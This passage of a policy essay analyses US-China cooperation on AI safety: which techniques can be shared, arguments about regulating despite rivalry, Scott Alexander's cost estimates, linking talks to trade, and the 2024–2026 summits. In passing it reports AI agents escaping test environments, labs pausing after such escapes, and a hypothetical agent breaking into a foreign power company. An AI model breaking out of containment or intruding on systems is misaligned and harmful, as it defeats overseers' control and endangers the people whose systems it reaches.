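Bucknall and colleagues examine four risks of cooperation between rivals on AI safety. Joint work might advance AI everywhere, help a country's rival more than the country itself, reveal national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm. They conclude that rivals could most easily cooperate on protocols, such as common procedures for reporting incidents, and on methods for checking claims about AI systems. They think cooperating on shared infrastructure and evaluations would be harder. The table combines their analysis with RAND's and ranks techniques by how much capability each would probably transfer.

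| What a government might share | Capability transferred | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Very little | They describe what went wrong, and authors can leave out the weaknesses that agents exploited |
| Safety frameworks and red lines | Very little | They mostly write down what both sides already know |
| Methods for checking claims | Little | They confirm facts about a system without improving it |
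| Tests of obedience, such as a shutdown test | Little | They show whether a model obeys, but not how to make it more powerful |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Moderate | A score gives developers a target to train towards |
| Research on how models work inside | Moderate and hard to predict | It occasionally leads to more efficient designs |
| Shared data centres | High | The same processors can train a dangerous model |
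| Training methods | High | They make a model serve its owner better, whatever the owner wants |

Incident reports come first partly because Americans could learn from Chinese practice. When RAND published its commentary in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still discussing how such a scheme might work. The two governments might still disagree about whose definition of an incident to use. Bucknall and colleagues point out that states and companies often use international standards to favour themselves.

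Tests are harder to classify because the same test can measure a danger and help someone create it. An evaluation of how well a model breaks into computers can become training material for a model that does so. Good testers also use tricks to draw out a model's best performance. One of the simplest was to tell a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its results on many tasks. Some developers later built this into their products. An American tester who shared a new trick would be helping Chinese companies improve their models. In such cases, Sheehan would discuss the general approach to testing rather than the test itself.

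Joint testing goes further than sharing a method. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, wrote in China Daily that the two countries could do joint research and red-team testing, in which experts attack a system to find its faults, even with different laws. Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious, because joint exercises may require giving the other side's experts privileged access to models and testing systems.

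Interpretability research studies how models work inside to show engineers why they behave as they do. RAND reports that discoveries in this field have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs were no safer, but they let developers with fewer processors, such as Chinese companies under chip controls, do more.

The best-known training method on the list is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that earn higher ratings. RAND notes that developers could use it to teach a model either respect for freedom or loyalty to the Communist Party. Washington cannot withhold the method now, because researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017 and Chinese companies have used it for years. Washington could bargain only with something newer that American laboratories had kept to themselves.

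Keeping safety work secret would mean cutting existing ties between Chinese and American researchers. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often write AI safety papers with Americans, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Advances in AI capability have also passed in both directions through such ties. In 2015, for example, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper models and that developers around the world adopted.

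### Why the price is hard to collect

Suppose Washington has a new method that makes models obey shutdown commands without making them more capable. Beijing will make concessions to get it only if it fears losing control of Chinese models. If Beijing has no such fear, it will offer nothing, and its laboratories, which need the method most, will go without it. If Beijing is afraid, it will make concessions, but it will also set its own researchers to work on the problem and offer less as they make progress. So Washington would have the least bargaining power when Beijing is unconcerned, which is also when sharing the method would do the most good.

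Safety methods that also make a model more powerful are easier to trade, because Beijing would want them whatever it thought of the danger. But sharing them would give away part of Washington's lead, so Washington would have good reason to withhold them. It could then offer only methods that improve safety alone, which Beijing may not value.

Refusing to share safety work could also weaken Washington's warnings. It has told Beijing that escaped AI threatens everyone. If it then withheld a remedy, Chinese officials could reasonably doubt how frightened it was, and might conclude that the warnings had been a negotiating tactic. Sharing the method for free would be better evidence of fear, since a government would seldom give a rival something valuable without a reason.

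Beijing would also see the refusal as part of a pattern. In The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says each country wants to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint". Chips are already one chokepoint. If safety methods became another, China would have a reason to develop different methods and to distrust the American ones when the United States eventually offered them.

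Washington still has good reasons to withhold a method that would help China build stronger weapons. It should share such a method only if Beijing offers something worth more than the lost lead. That would be an ordinary decision about exporting a technology, even if the method is called "safety."

### "China will not slow down"

Governments more often hold back safety measures at home, and they rarely describe this as bargaining. An official says the United States should wait to adopt a proposed rule because it would slow American companies and China would not adopt the same rule. Since nobody is asking China to adopt it, the delay is indefinite.

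In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". The title refers to what happens when each country removes its safeguards for fear of the other, and both become less safe. Abiri describes how politicians and companies both use this reasoning. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to beat China, though it never became law. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

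Abiri argues that sacrificing safety for speed makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies down, and a faster country is a safer one. He disputes that a lead would last, citing measurements in which the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also disputes that rules slow companies down, arguing that clear ones reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. And he denies that speed brings safety, because racing spreads dangerous abilities and puts systems into use before anyone can control them.

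Abiri's case against a lasting lead is weaker than it looks. Any one American advance may reach China within months, but by then American laboratories have usually made another. Epoch AI puts the average gap at about seven months, which would be impossible if the lead disappeared. A better conclusion is that a short period without rules gives companies a short advantage, which they must keep renewing. Abiri's claim that environmental standards created the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD is also too strong, since both depended on subsidies and cheaper batteries as well.

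China's record is better evidence that a country can regulate AI without losing the race. Sheehan judges that China's AI regulations did not dramatically slow innovation, though the same rules might do more harm in the United States. China already makes companies register and test their models, so an American who says it will never accept rules for AI is mistaken.

President Trump made the argument about China bluntly on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay on slowing AI. He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). He said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added, "Don't kill the Golden Goose", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy'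 on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*.

China's foreign ministry complained about the same essay that day. Trump also had reasons at home to dismiss the critics. The Korea Times notes that many voters opposed new data centres and feared for their jobs, that congressional elections were due in November, and that talk of a slowdown had pushed down share prices that morning.

In the same post, Trump boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He had not waited for Beijing to restrain a Chinese company first. He therefore objected to limits that other people proposed but was willing to impose some of his own. Vice President JD Vance said the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" but that AI companies' requests for regulation felt "a little bit to me like a bit of a Trojan horse". Vance's suspicion has some basis,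 since a large company can often afford to comply with a rule that would ruin a small competitor.

IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* reports that Trump also argued against separate state rules, saying they would let China gain ground, and wanted one federal standard instead. This is a reasonable objection to having fifty different sets of rules, but not to safety rules altogether, since a federal standard could be strict.

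Companies can also make their restraint depend on rivals. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it changed the policy so that it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. That competitor could be OpenAI or Google as well as a Chinese company.

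There is a good argument for the change, because a careful company that stops while less careful ones continue may hardly reduce the danger and loses its influence over what happens next. But only one company can have a significant lead over all the others. If every company adopted Anthropic's condition, the pledge would bind at most one of them, and it would bind none in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. An offer to pause if competitors also paused would address the same worry and could still lead to a joint halt.

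Anthropic remained free to pause without a lead, as it did in August when it paused its riskier training environments. It also supports discussing safety with Chinese experts, but expects a larger American lead to help those discussions too. This leaves open what Anthropic would do if the lead never grew.

### What safety rules cost in the race

The writer Scott Alexander has tried to estimate the cost in Astral Codex Ten, where he looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These would mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

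Alexander started with METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit organisations that already run such tests, and estimated their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. Since companies pay higher salaries, he allowed $25 million for OpenAI to repeat the work. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People who worked at AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of rules, which he expected to include outside audits and devices that report where chips are.

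If the United States could previously train a model ten times bigger than China's best, Alexander's 2% cost would reduce that to about 9.8 times. This reduction can be converted into time using his rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in computing power equals a lead of one to two years.

| Change | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| Training costs rise by 2%, as Alexander expects | 3 to 6 days |
| Training costs rise by 10% | 2 to 4 weeks |
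| Ten rules each raise training costs by 10% | 5 to 10 months |
| Chip sales cut the US advantage from tenfold to twofold | 8 to 17 months |

Alexander's strongest point is in the last line of the table. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that large sales of advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage to about twofold. By these figures, the sales would shrink the American lead by roughly eighty times as much as the safety rules would. He complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, have supported selling the chips.

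Washington has since allowed H200 sales to China, but PolitiFact reports that Nvidia may sell no more than half as many there as it sells to American customers, and that the government takes a 25% tariff. Later estimates put the American advantage at about sixteenfold, above Alexander's tenfold figure. A larger advantage would not change how many days of the lead a 2% cost takes away, but more of the lead would remain afterwards.

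Other assumptions matter more. Alexander's percentages are small because he divides the cost of the rules by an enormous training budget. For a company that spends $2.5 billion on a model, the same $250 million would add 10%. The same rules would therefore add proportionally more to costs in a country with several smaller developers than in one with a few very large ones. SB 53 and similar laws reduce this problem by applying mainly to the biggest companies.

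He also converts delay into money, although money cannot make up for some delays. If a regulator took two months to approve a model, the company would lose two months of sales however rich it was. The United States might lose much less than two months of its lead, because the company's researchers could start on the next model in the meantime and Chinese companies would have to wait longer to copy the finished one. But a rule that stopped training for two months could delay the next model by the full two months.

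The rules under discussion have also become more demanding. In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory outside tests for the most powerful models, including tests for loss of control, and government power to block unsafe releases (*Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*, 2026). The tests alone might still cost no more than a few per cent. A blocked release could cost far more, but this would happen only if a model had failed.

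Alexander usefully distinguishes rules for the few companies that train models from rules for everyone who uses them. He thinks China's best chance is to put AI to work faster across its economy, so he worries more about laws such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which requires yearly assessments from institutions that use AI for decisions. He argues that safety measures barely affect schools and hospitals. That argument was more convincing before AI agents began to break out of their test environments. Limits on what agents may do without a person's approval would affect any business that uses them, and could slow AI adoption in the United States, the area where he thinks China is strongest.

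Alexander's estimate of a few days' delay therefore holds for the rules he examined, but it does not show that all safety measures would cause so little delay. He says that ten rules costing 10% each could change the outcome of a close race. The estimate also leaves out the delays that can occur without safety measures. OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack was longer than the whole delay he estimated.

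### Measures worth taking alone

A government can sort proposed safety measures by asking whether it would want each one even if its rival never adopted it. Suppose, for illustration, that a shutdown test costs $250 million for each new model and cuts from 2% to 1% the chance of an accident that would cost the country $50 billion. The test prevents an average of $500 million in losses, so it is worth running even if no Chinese company ever does the same.

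Protection against theft passes the same test. Alexander points out that a secure data centre makes it harder for an AI system to escape or a Chinese spy to get in, and that SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their unreleased models. Chips that report their location could one day help governments check a joint pause, and would also help Washington catch smugglers now. Incident reports let American companies learn from one another's failures before their own agents repeat them.

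Alexander adds that modest rules may have the political benefit of preventing harsh ones. After a serious accident, a frightened government might restrict AI as suddenly as governments tightened air travel rules after the attacks of September 2001. American restraint could also help Chinese officials who want more caution, because people in China are debating whether the country can be cautious without falling behind while America races ahead. This second benefit is less certain, since other Chinese officials could treat American caution as a chance to catch up.

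Some measures do weaken a country's competitive position. If the United States cancelled the largest training runs for a year or capped the computing power of every American laboratory, it would give up much of its lead, and the safety benefit would shrink if China carried on. For these measures, the objection that China will not slow down is serious, and so is the proposal to make American restraint conditional on China's.

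A safety measure can also benefit a country without benefiting the company that takes it. A laboratory that spends a month on extra tests may lose customers to another American laboratory that does not. Washington can solve this without China's agreement by requiring both to run the tests. A company that dislikes the rule still has reason to talk about competition with China, because that sounds more patriotic than talking about an American competitor.

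Waiting for China would be especially odd for the United States, which has the most advanced models. American laboratories will probably be the first to build systems that are hard to control, so a shutdown rule that takes effect only when China adopts one would leave those systems untested when testing is most needed. China would take a smaller risk, for now, by postponing its own rules until Washington acted, because its models are less advanced.

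### Acting in parallel or waiting for an exchange

Sheehan proposes that the two governments pursue "AI safety in parallel". Each would make its own AI safer, whatever the other did, because this serves its security. They would still talk, to share warnings and testing methods and to learn what precautions the other takes. He expects that without this knowledge, leaders in both countries will assume that their rival has given up on safety to win. The plan does not depend on a binding agreement, though one would be welcome.

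Sheehan firmly opposes letting China offer more safety in exchange for looser chip controls. Making advanced AI safe is a complicated, changing problem that needs people who want to solve it, and a half-hearted concession to a foreign government would not produce them. A Chinese laboratory that tested its models only to obtain chips would have good reason to choose an easy test. Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only a bargain.

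A negotiator could reply that a country which acts first gives away something it could have traded. Once all American laboratories run a shutdown test, Washington can no longer offer the test to Beijing as a concession. Beijing benefits from safer American models without giving anything in return, and may decide that it is better off waiting. Officials used similar reasoning when they told Congress that a vote against missile defence would undercut the American negotiators in the SALT talks.

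The reply works only for measures that a government would rather avoid. Suppose a shutdown rule would be worth 10 a year to Washington, and Beijing might concede something worth 6 to see it adopted. Even if Washington were certain to get the concession after holding the rule back for a year, it would have given up 10 to gain 6. Beijing could work this out too, and would concede nothing for the rule, just as Moscow would have conceded nothing to stop a weapon that Washington was about to cancel.

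Now suppose that postponing a large training run would harm Washington by 10 and benefit Beijing by 15. Washington has no reason to postpone it alone, but Beijing has a reason to offer something in return. The negotiator is right to save this kind of restraint for an exchange. Sheehan's approach and the negotiator's therefore conflict less than they seem to, as long as officials are honest about which measures belong in which group. They will be tempted to describe any rule that a powerful company dislikes as something to save for the talks.

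A unilateral step can also bring a response without a bargain. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships, and he invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. An attempted coup in Moscow that August had made both governments worry about who controlled the Soviet warheads, and that worry helped bring about the exchange.

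Bush was giving up weapons for which the American armed forces had little use after the Cold War, so the step was worth taking even if Gorbachev had ignored it. The Soviet Union was also weak and close to collapse, unlike China. Beijing may not respond to an American shutdown rule in eight days, or at all. But Washington would lose little by trying, and its own laboratories would be running the test either way.

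Sheehan concedes that parallel action might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. It would do least about the largest training runs, because neither government wants to give them up alone. If those became the main danger, the two governments would have to bargain over them, and officials who had spent several years comparing tests and incidents would at least know whom to contact. American experts had that kind of contact with Soviet experts when they explained the locks to them, but not with Chinese experts when they considered helping China.

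## Linking safety talks to trade or keeping them apart

When Trump and Xi discussed AI in 2026, they were also arguing about tariffs, soybeans, chips and Taiwan. Subjects can be on the same agenda without being linked, as long as progress on one does not depend on progress on another.

### Linkage as Kissinger practised it

As Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger made linkage famous. In his memoir *White House Years* (1979), he distinguishes links that a negotiator creates on purpose from links that exist anyway, because a great power's conduct in one place affects how others treat it elsewhere. In February 1969, Nixon wrote to his senior officials that crisis in one place and real cooperation in another could not continue for long at the same time.

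At the time, Moscow wanted talks on long-range nuclear weapons. Washington delayed them, hoping for Soviet help in Vietnam and the Middle East. In April Kissinger suggested to the Soviet ambassador that an American envoy go to Moscow to open the arms talks and meet a North Vietnamese representative on the same trip. Nothing came of the proposal, and the arms talks began that November with the war no closer to ending. Moscow supplied North Vietnam but could not simply order it to settle, so it may not have been able to give Washington the help it wanted there.

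Linkage seemed to work better in May 1972. Two weeks before he was due in Moscow for a summit, Nixon announced that the United States was mining North Vietnam's harbours. Brezhnev could have cancelled the summit over this attack on an ally, but he went ahead with it. He had good reason to, because he wanted the arms agreements, more trade, and West Germany's approval of a treaty accepting Europe's post-war borders.

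In December 1974, over Kissinger's opposition, Congress passed a law that made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. Moscow rejected the trade agreement the next month, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. Soviet leaders had allowed more people to leave while diplomats handled the matter quietly, but a public condition made further concessions look like giving in to American pressure. Xi might react the same way if Washington publicly offered lower tariffs in return for safety tests on Chinese models.

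### Larger deals, and a reason to attend

The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett set out the basic case for linkage in a 1979 article. Two proposals that would each fail alone can succeed together if each side gains more from one than it loses on the other. For example, if Washington wanted China to test its most advanced models before release and Beijing wanted lower tariffs, they might agree to both together.

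| Proposal | Value to Washington | Value to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| China tests its models before release | 10 | −4 |
| The United States cuts tariffs | −5 | 9 |
| Both together | 5 | 5 |
| Both, plus fewer US arms sales to Taiwan | −15 | 13 |

Beijing would refuse the tests alone and Washington would refuse the tariff cuts alone, but both would accept the two together. The last row adds a reduction in arms sales, with an assumed value of 8 to Beijing and −20 to Washington. Washington would then refuse the whole package, so a larger package is not always easier to agree on.

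Taiwan is likely to be added to linked talks because Xi raises it at every opportunity. *Xi Comes to Washington*, a briefing by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, advised Trump to base decisions on arms sales on Taiwan's needs and US law, and never to use them as leverage with Beijing.

Linking safety talks to trade can also persuade a reluctant government to attend. A government that does not fear losing control of AI has little reason to send senior people, and may regard attending as a favour. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July 2026 Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. An official who believes this will want something in return for attending.

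Trade supplied that reason in 2026. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from CSIS, another Washington think tank, judged that Beijing wanted to prolong the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. The two presidents planned four meetings in a year, and each meeting gave officials a deadline for producing something on AI. Neither government is known to have made its AI promises depend on tariffs, so this is weaker than linkage. It may still be enough, because even officials who want a separate agreement on AI need their leaders' attention.

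### How other quarrels interrupt talks

In September 2021, John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, was trying to keep climate change separate from disputes between the United States and China. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told him that the United States wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too.

Eleven months later Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On 5 August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States, along with cooperation on drugs, crime and illegal migration, and cancelled three sets of military talks. Kerry complained that China was punishing the whole world. In November the two presidents agreed to resume the climate talks, but a working group the countries had announced in 2021 was still not operating two years later.

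The suspension apparently did little to slow China's own climate measures. The country installed about 87 gigawatts of solar power in 2022 and more than twice as much in 2023, because it wanted the electricity and the industry. If Beijing walked out of AI talks, Chinese laboratories could likewise continue safety work that serves their own interests, but they would be less likely to continue measures that Beijing had accepted only as part of a bargain.

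The dispute over Taiwan also interrupted talks on nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials had met in Washington in November 2023 for their first arms-control consultation in nearly five years. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it had suspended discussions about another round because of US arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing gave up little by doing this, because it has far fewer warheads than the United States and had shown no great interest in the American proposals. The talks mattered more to Washington, which made them convenient to suspend in protest.

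The risk grows with the number of disputes that can stop the talks. Suppose five independent disputes each have a 10% chance of stopping the talks in a given year. The talks then have a 59% chance of lasting one year without interruption and a 35% chance of lasting two. If an interruption wiped out the whole year's benefit, a package that would otherwise bring 5 units of benefit a year would bring about 3 on average in its first year. A smaller agreement that brought 3 units a year would do about as well if no dispute could interrupt it.

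For an emergency channel, the timing of an interruption matters even more than its likelihood. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China refused. Its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. American officials tend to see such a channel as a tool for bad times, while Beijing has often treated its use as a benefit of good relations. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a quarrel over Taiwan, the two governments could therefore have no working channel for dealing with it.

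### Gorbachev unties a package

Gorbachev went to Reykjavik in October 1986 with a package that tied cuts in medium- and long-range missiles to limits on Reagan's missile shield, and left without an agreement. On 25 February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him in a memorandum to split up the package. The Politburo agreed the next day, and on 28 February Gorbachev publicly offered a separate agreement on medium-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty a little over nine months later.

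Dropping the demand about missile defence removed an obstacle that had blocked a deal both leaders otherwise wanted. The negotiators still had to agree on inspections and on shorter-range missiles, and Gorbachev had other reasons to want a treaty. Moscow kept a similar condition on a deal over long-range missiles until September 1989, when its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, dropped it. The two countries signed the resulting START treaty in July 1991.

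Reagan had shown at Reykjavik that he would not trade away the missile defense shield, and the Soviet Union got the American missiles out of Europe even though he kept it. Both facts weaken the possible objection that Gorbachev dropped linkage too early.

Separating the talks on medium-range missiles from other issues worked because the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted that agreement for its own sake. The United States and China could likewise both want a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A joint slowdown in AI development is more doubtful as a separate agreement, because the government that fears AI less may accept it only if it gets something else in return.

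### Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement and no date for another. The delegations did not agree on whether it was about the dangers of AI or about American restrictions on China, which the Chinese side criticised. On the same day, Biden announced that he was raising the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100%.

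Biden and Xi themselves made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not say whether AI could identify an incoming attack or recommend a response. Allowing either would leave a president to approve a decision that software had largely made. The agenda also included Taiwan, Chinese hacking and North Korea's support for Russia.

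On 2 December Washington tightened its chip controls, and the next day Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement, which was easy to keep because neither is known to have planned to let a machine launch a nuclear weapon. The minerals were still part of the bargaining two years later, when The Straits Times reported that China had suspended the ban until late November 2026.

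Official talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years, by Thorbecke's count. During the trade war of 2025, US tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%, according to The Independent News' *Trump-Xi talks go beyond trade* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, that October, but it did not restart the AI talks. China suspended controls on rare earths and promised to buy American farm products, and the United States reduced some tariffs.

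Experts without official positions, and some officials acting privately, kept meeting. Thorbecke counts a dozen such discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. Chinese safety research evidently did not need official talks to grow. Thorbecke cites research by Concordia AI, a group that studies AI safety in China, which found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Company practice was weaker. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release in the past year.

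### Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing for a summit from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credits the summit with helping to move AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". Reuters reported in July that the two governments had begun preparing official AI talks. The agenda was still mixed, with Asia Times expecting the September summit to cover both the risks of advanced models and the protection of intellectual property, on which the two governments oppose each other.

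AI was a small part of the May summit. The presidents also discussed Taiwan, Iran and North Korea, and created a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the results as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals.

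Xi arrived in Washington in September after discouraging speeches from US officials. Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). Two days before the summit, Trump told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". Xi asked for the two countries to combine their strengths instead of guarding against each other (The Korea Times, *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump*, 2026).

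The US and Chinese presidents agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reports. But CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts* (2026) described a plan for each country to cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods as the clearest breakthrough. The presidents extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, rather than by the year analysts had expected.

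The governments did not specify which incidents they would report. Paul Triolo suggested to VOA that the trigger could be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese university's server and copied some files, Washington would report it under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's.

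A low reporting threshold would give engineers more warnings, many of them about failures with no serious consequences. Governments would accept a high threshold more easily, but it would hide smaller failures they could learn from before a disaster. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. The channel is of little use for deliberate attacks, since a government that ordered one is unlikely to report it.

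Triolo added that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A report that an agent had broken into a system might reveal a weakness in that system, or what the agent could do. McGuire, the former Biden official, doubted that the two governments could go much further than the September results for now, because China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up.

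### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two governments expected to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and had agreed to set up the direct channel. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports this alongside the tariff cuts, better access for investors, and earlier Chinese promises to import at least 25 million tons of soybeans and 10 million tons of coal over two years.

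He did not commit the United States to any slowdown. A laboratory could do everything on his list while training its next model as fast as it liked. He did not say which tests the two governments would exchange, or what either would do if a model failed one. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later, Washington issued its new rule on chips.

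Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that Trump also raised Iran, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and his wish for Xi to "do more for our farmers". George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told her that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls and could help build trust. The Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, six days before the two leaders met.

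Bessent is the main source for the understanding on humans in military decisions, and his wording varied. He told CNBC that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone that chooses its own target, while the second might cover only the order to begin the operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

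The day after the summit, Trump announced the joint guardrails, again without details. Bessent meanwhile tried to keep the military understanding separate from everything else, saying in a Reuters report on AsiaOne that competition over AI would not affect it. That promise is easier to make about a general principle than about a limit on something either country wants to build.

### Miami and the January deadline

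The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026). *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had stripped down the summit's agenda. The joint guardrails would be an obvious subject for the two leaders, but they also urgently need to complete the tariff cuts and decide what happens to the trade truce, which expires less than four weeks after the meeting.

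In late November Washington also proposed new tariffs of up to 20% on Chinese goods. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes both countries as "stockpiling bargaining chips". It counts Beijing's closer ties with North Korea as one of China's chips, since Xi may be the only person who could arrange another meeting between Trump and Kim Jong Un.

A deadline like this can help or damage AI talks. Two leaders who need something to announce may approve guardrails that their officials have already drafted. If the drafting is unfinished, they may announce another vague principle, because tariffs will take up most of their time. If the truce collapses, Beijing could suspend the AI dialogue, as it suspended the climate talks, and lose little by doing so.

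### Whether the talks slowed anything

No US-Chinese agreement from Geneva to Shenzhen limits how large a model a laboratory may train, how much computing power it may use, or when it may release the model. The delays in 2026 had other causes. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their own agents escaped from tests, and the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks under its own powers. If any government measure slowed Chinese AI, it was more likely the chip controls, which the United States imposed without asking China.

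The talks might still slow AI development without an agreement to do so. If setting up the incident channel leads a government to require incident reports from its own companies, the government may learn of a fault early enough to stop a release. Neither government has promised to use the reports this way.

The talks were never meant to slow AI, so it would be unfair to judge them only by whether they did. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal for now was a conversation about how each country saw the risks and what it could do at home. An adviser who wants a slowdown should still count the talks as preparation for one.

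### Bargaining chips or a package

Thorbecke wants to keep trade and chips out of the talks. In her view, success means each government can see what the other fears and is doing about it, so that suspicion does not become "an excuse for reckless acceleration". She thinks Chinese officials need to be persuaded that AI safety is not another name for holding China back. Xi complained in July about countries "overstretching the national security concept", and Beijing has seen Washington use national security to justify blacklists and export controls. If American negotiators put chips and safety into one bargain, they would confirm Xi's suspicion.

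Someone who favours linking safety talks to trade would argue that presidents do not give up something as valuable as AI progress just to understand each other's fears better. Trump talks about farmers and Xi about export controls, so a safety agreement that offered nothing on either subject might be left to officials too junior to restrain a powerful company.

The record gives some support both to linking safety talks to trade and to keeping them apart. Biden and Xi reached the nuclear understanding in Lima without a trade deal, so leaders do not always need a package. The Busan truce was a package and brought no AI talks. In September 2026 AI and tariffs advanced together, but no public evidence shows that either depended on the other. None of the AI agreements required either country to give up much, so they cannot show whether leaders would accept a more demanding limit without a package.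 The argument for a package is strongest for such limits.

Thorbecke is therefore right about incident reports, shared tests and rules on nuclear launches. Both countries benefit from these whatever happens to tariffs, and making them conditional on trade would only create more ways to lose them. A joint limit on the largest training runs is different, because if one government wants it much more than the other, it will probably have to offer something in return. A concession on chips is at least closely related to the limit. A concession on soybeans would be a poor choice, because a bad harvest or a dispute over prices could then restart the race to train larger models.

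A summit can also produce an agreement that officials later keep separate from politics. At the Moscow summit in May 1972, the American and Soviet navies signed an agreement on incidents at sea, after years of dangerous harassment between their ships. Naval officers ran the agreement and reviewed it together almost every year, including after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II. The navies had a practical reason to keep talking, since their own sailors were at risk.

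The United States and China signed a similar maritime agreement in 1998, and Beijing cancelled meetings held under it after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Putting engineers in charge of an AI channel would therefore not be enough to protect it. In Miami, Trump could ask Xi for a written promise that neither country will suspend the incident channel during an unrelated dispute. If Xi refuses, Washington should expect to lose the channel in a crisis over Taiwan, and should arrange beforehand for American and Chinese laboratories to warn each other directly.

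## Checking that a promise to slow down is kept

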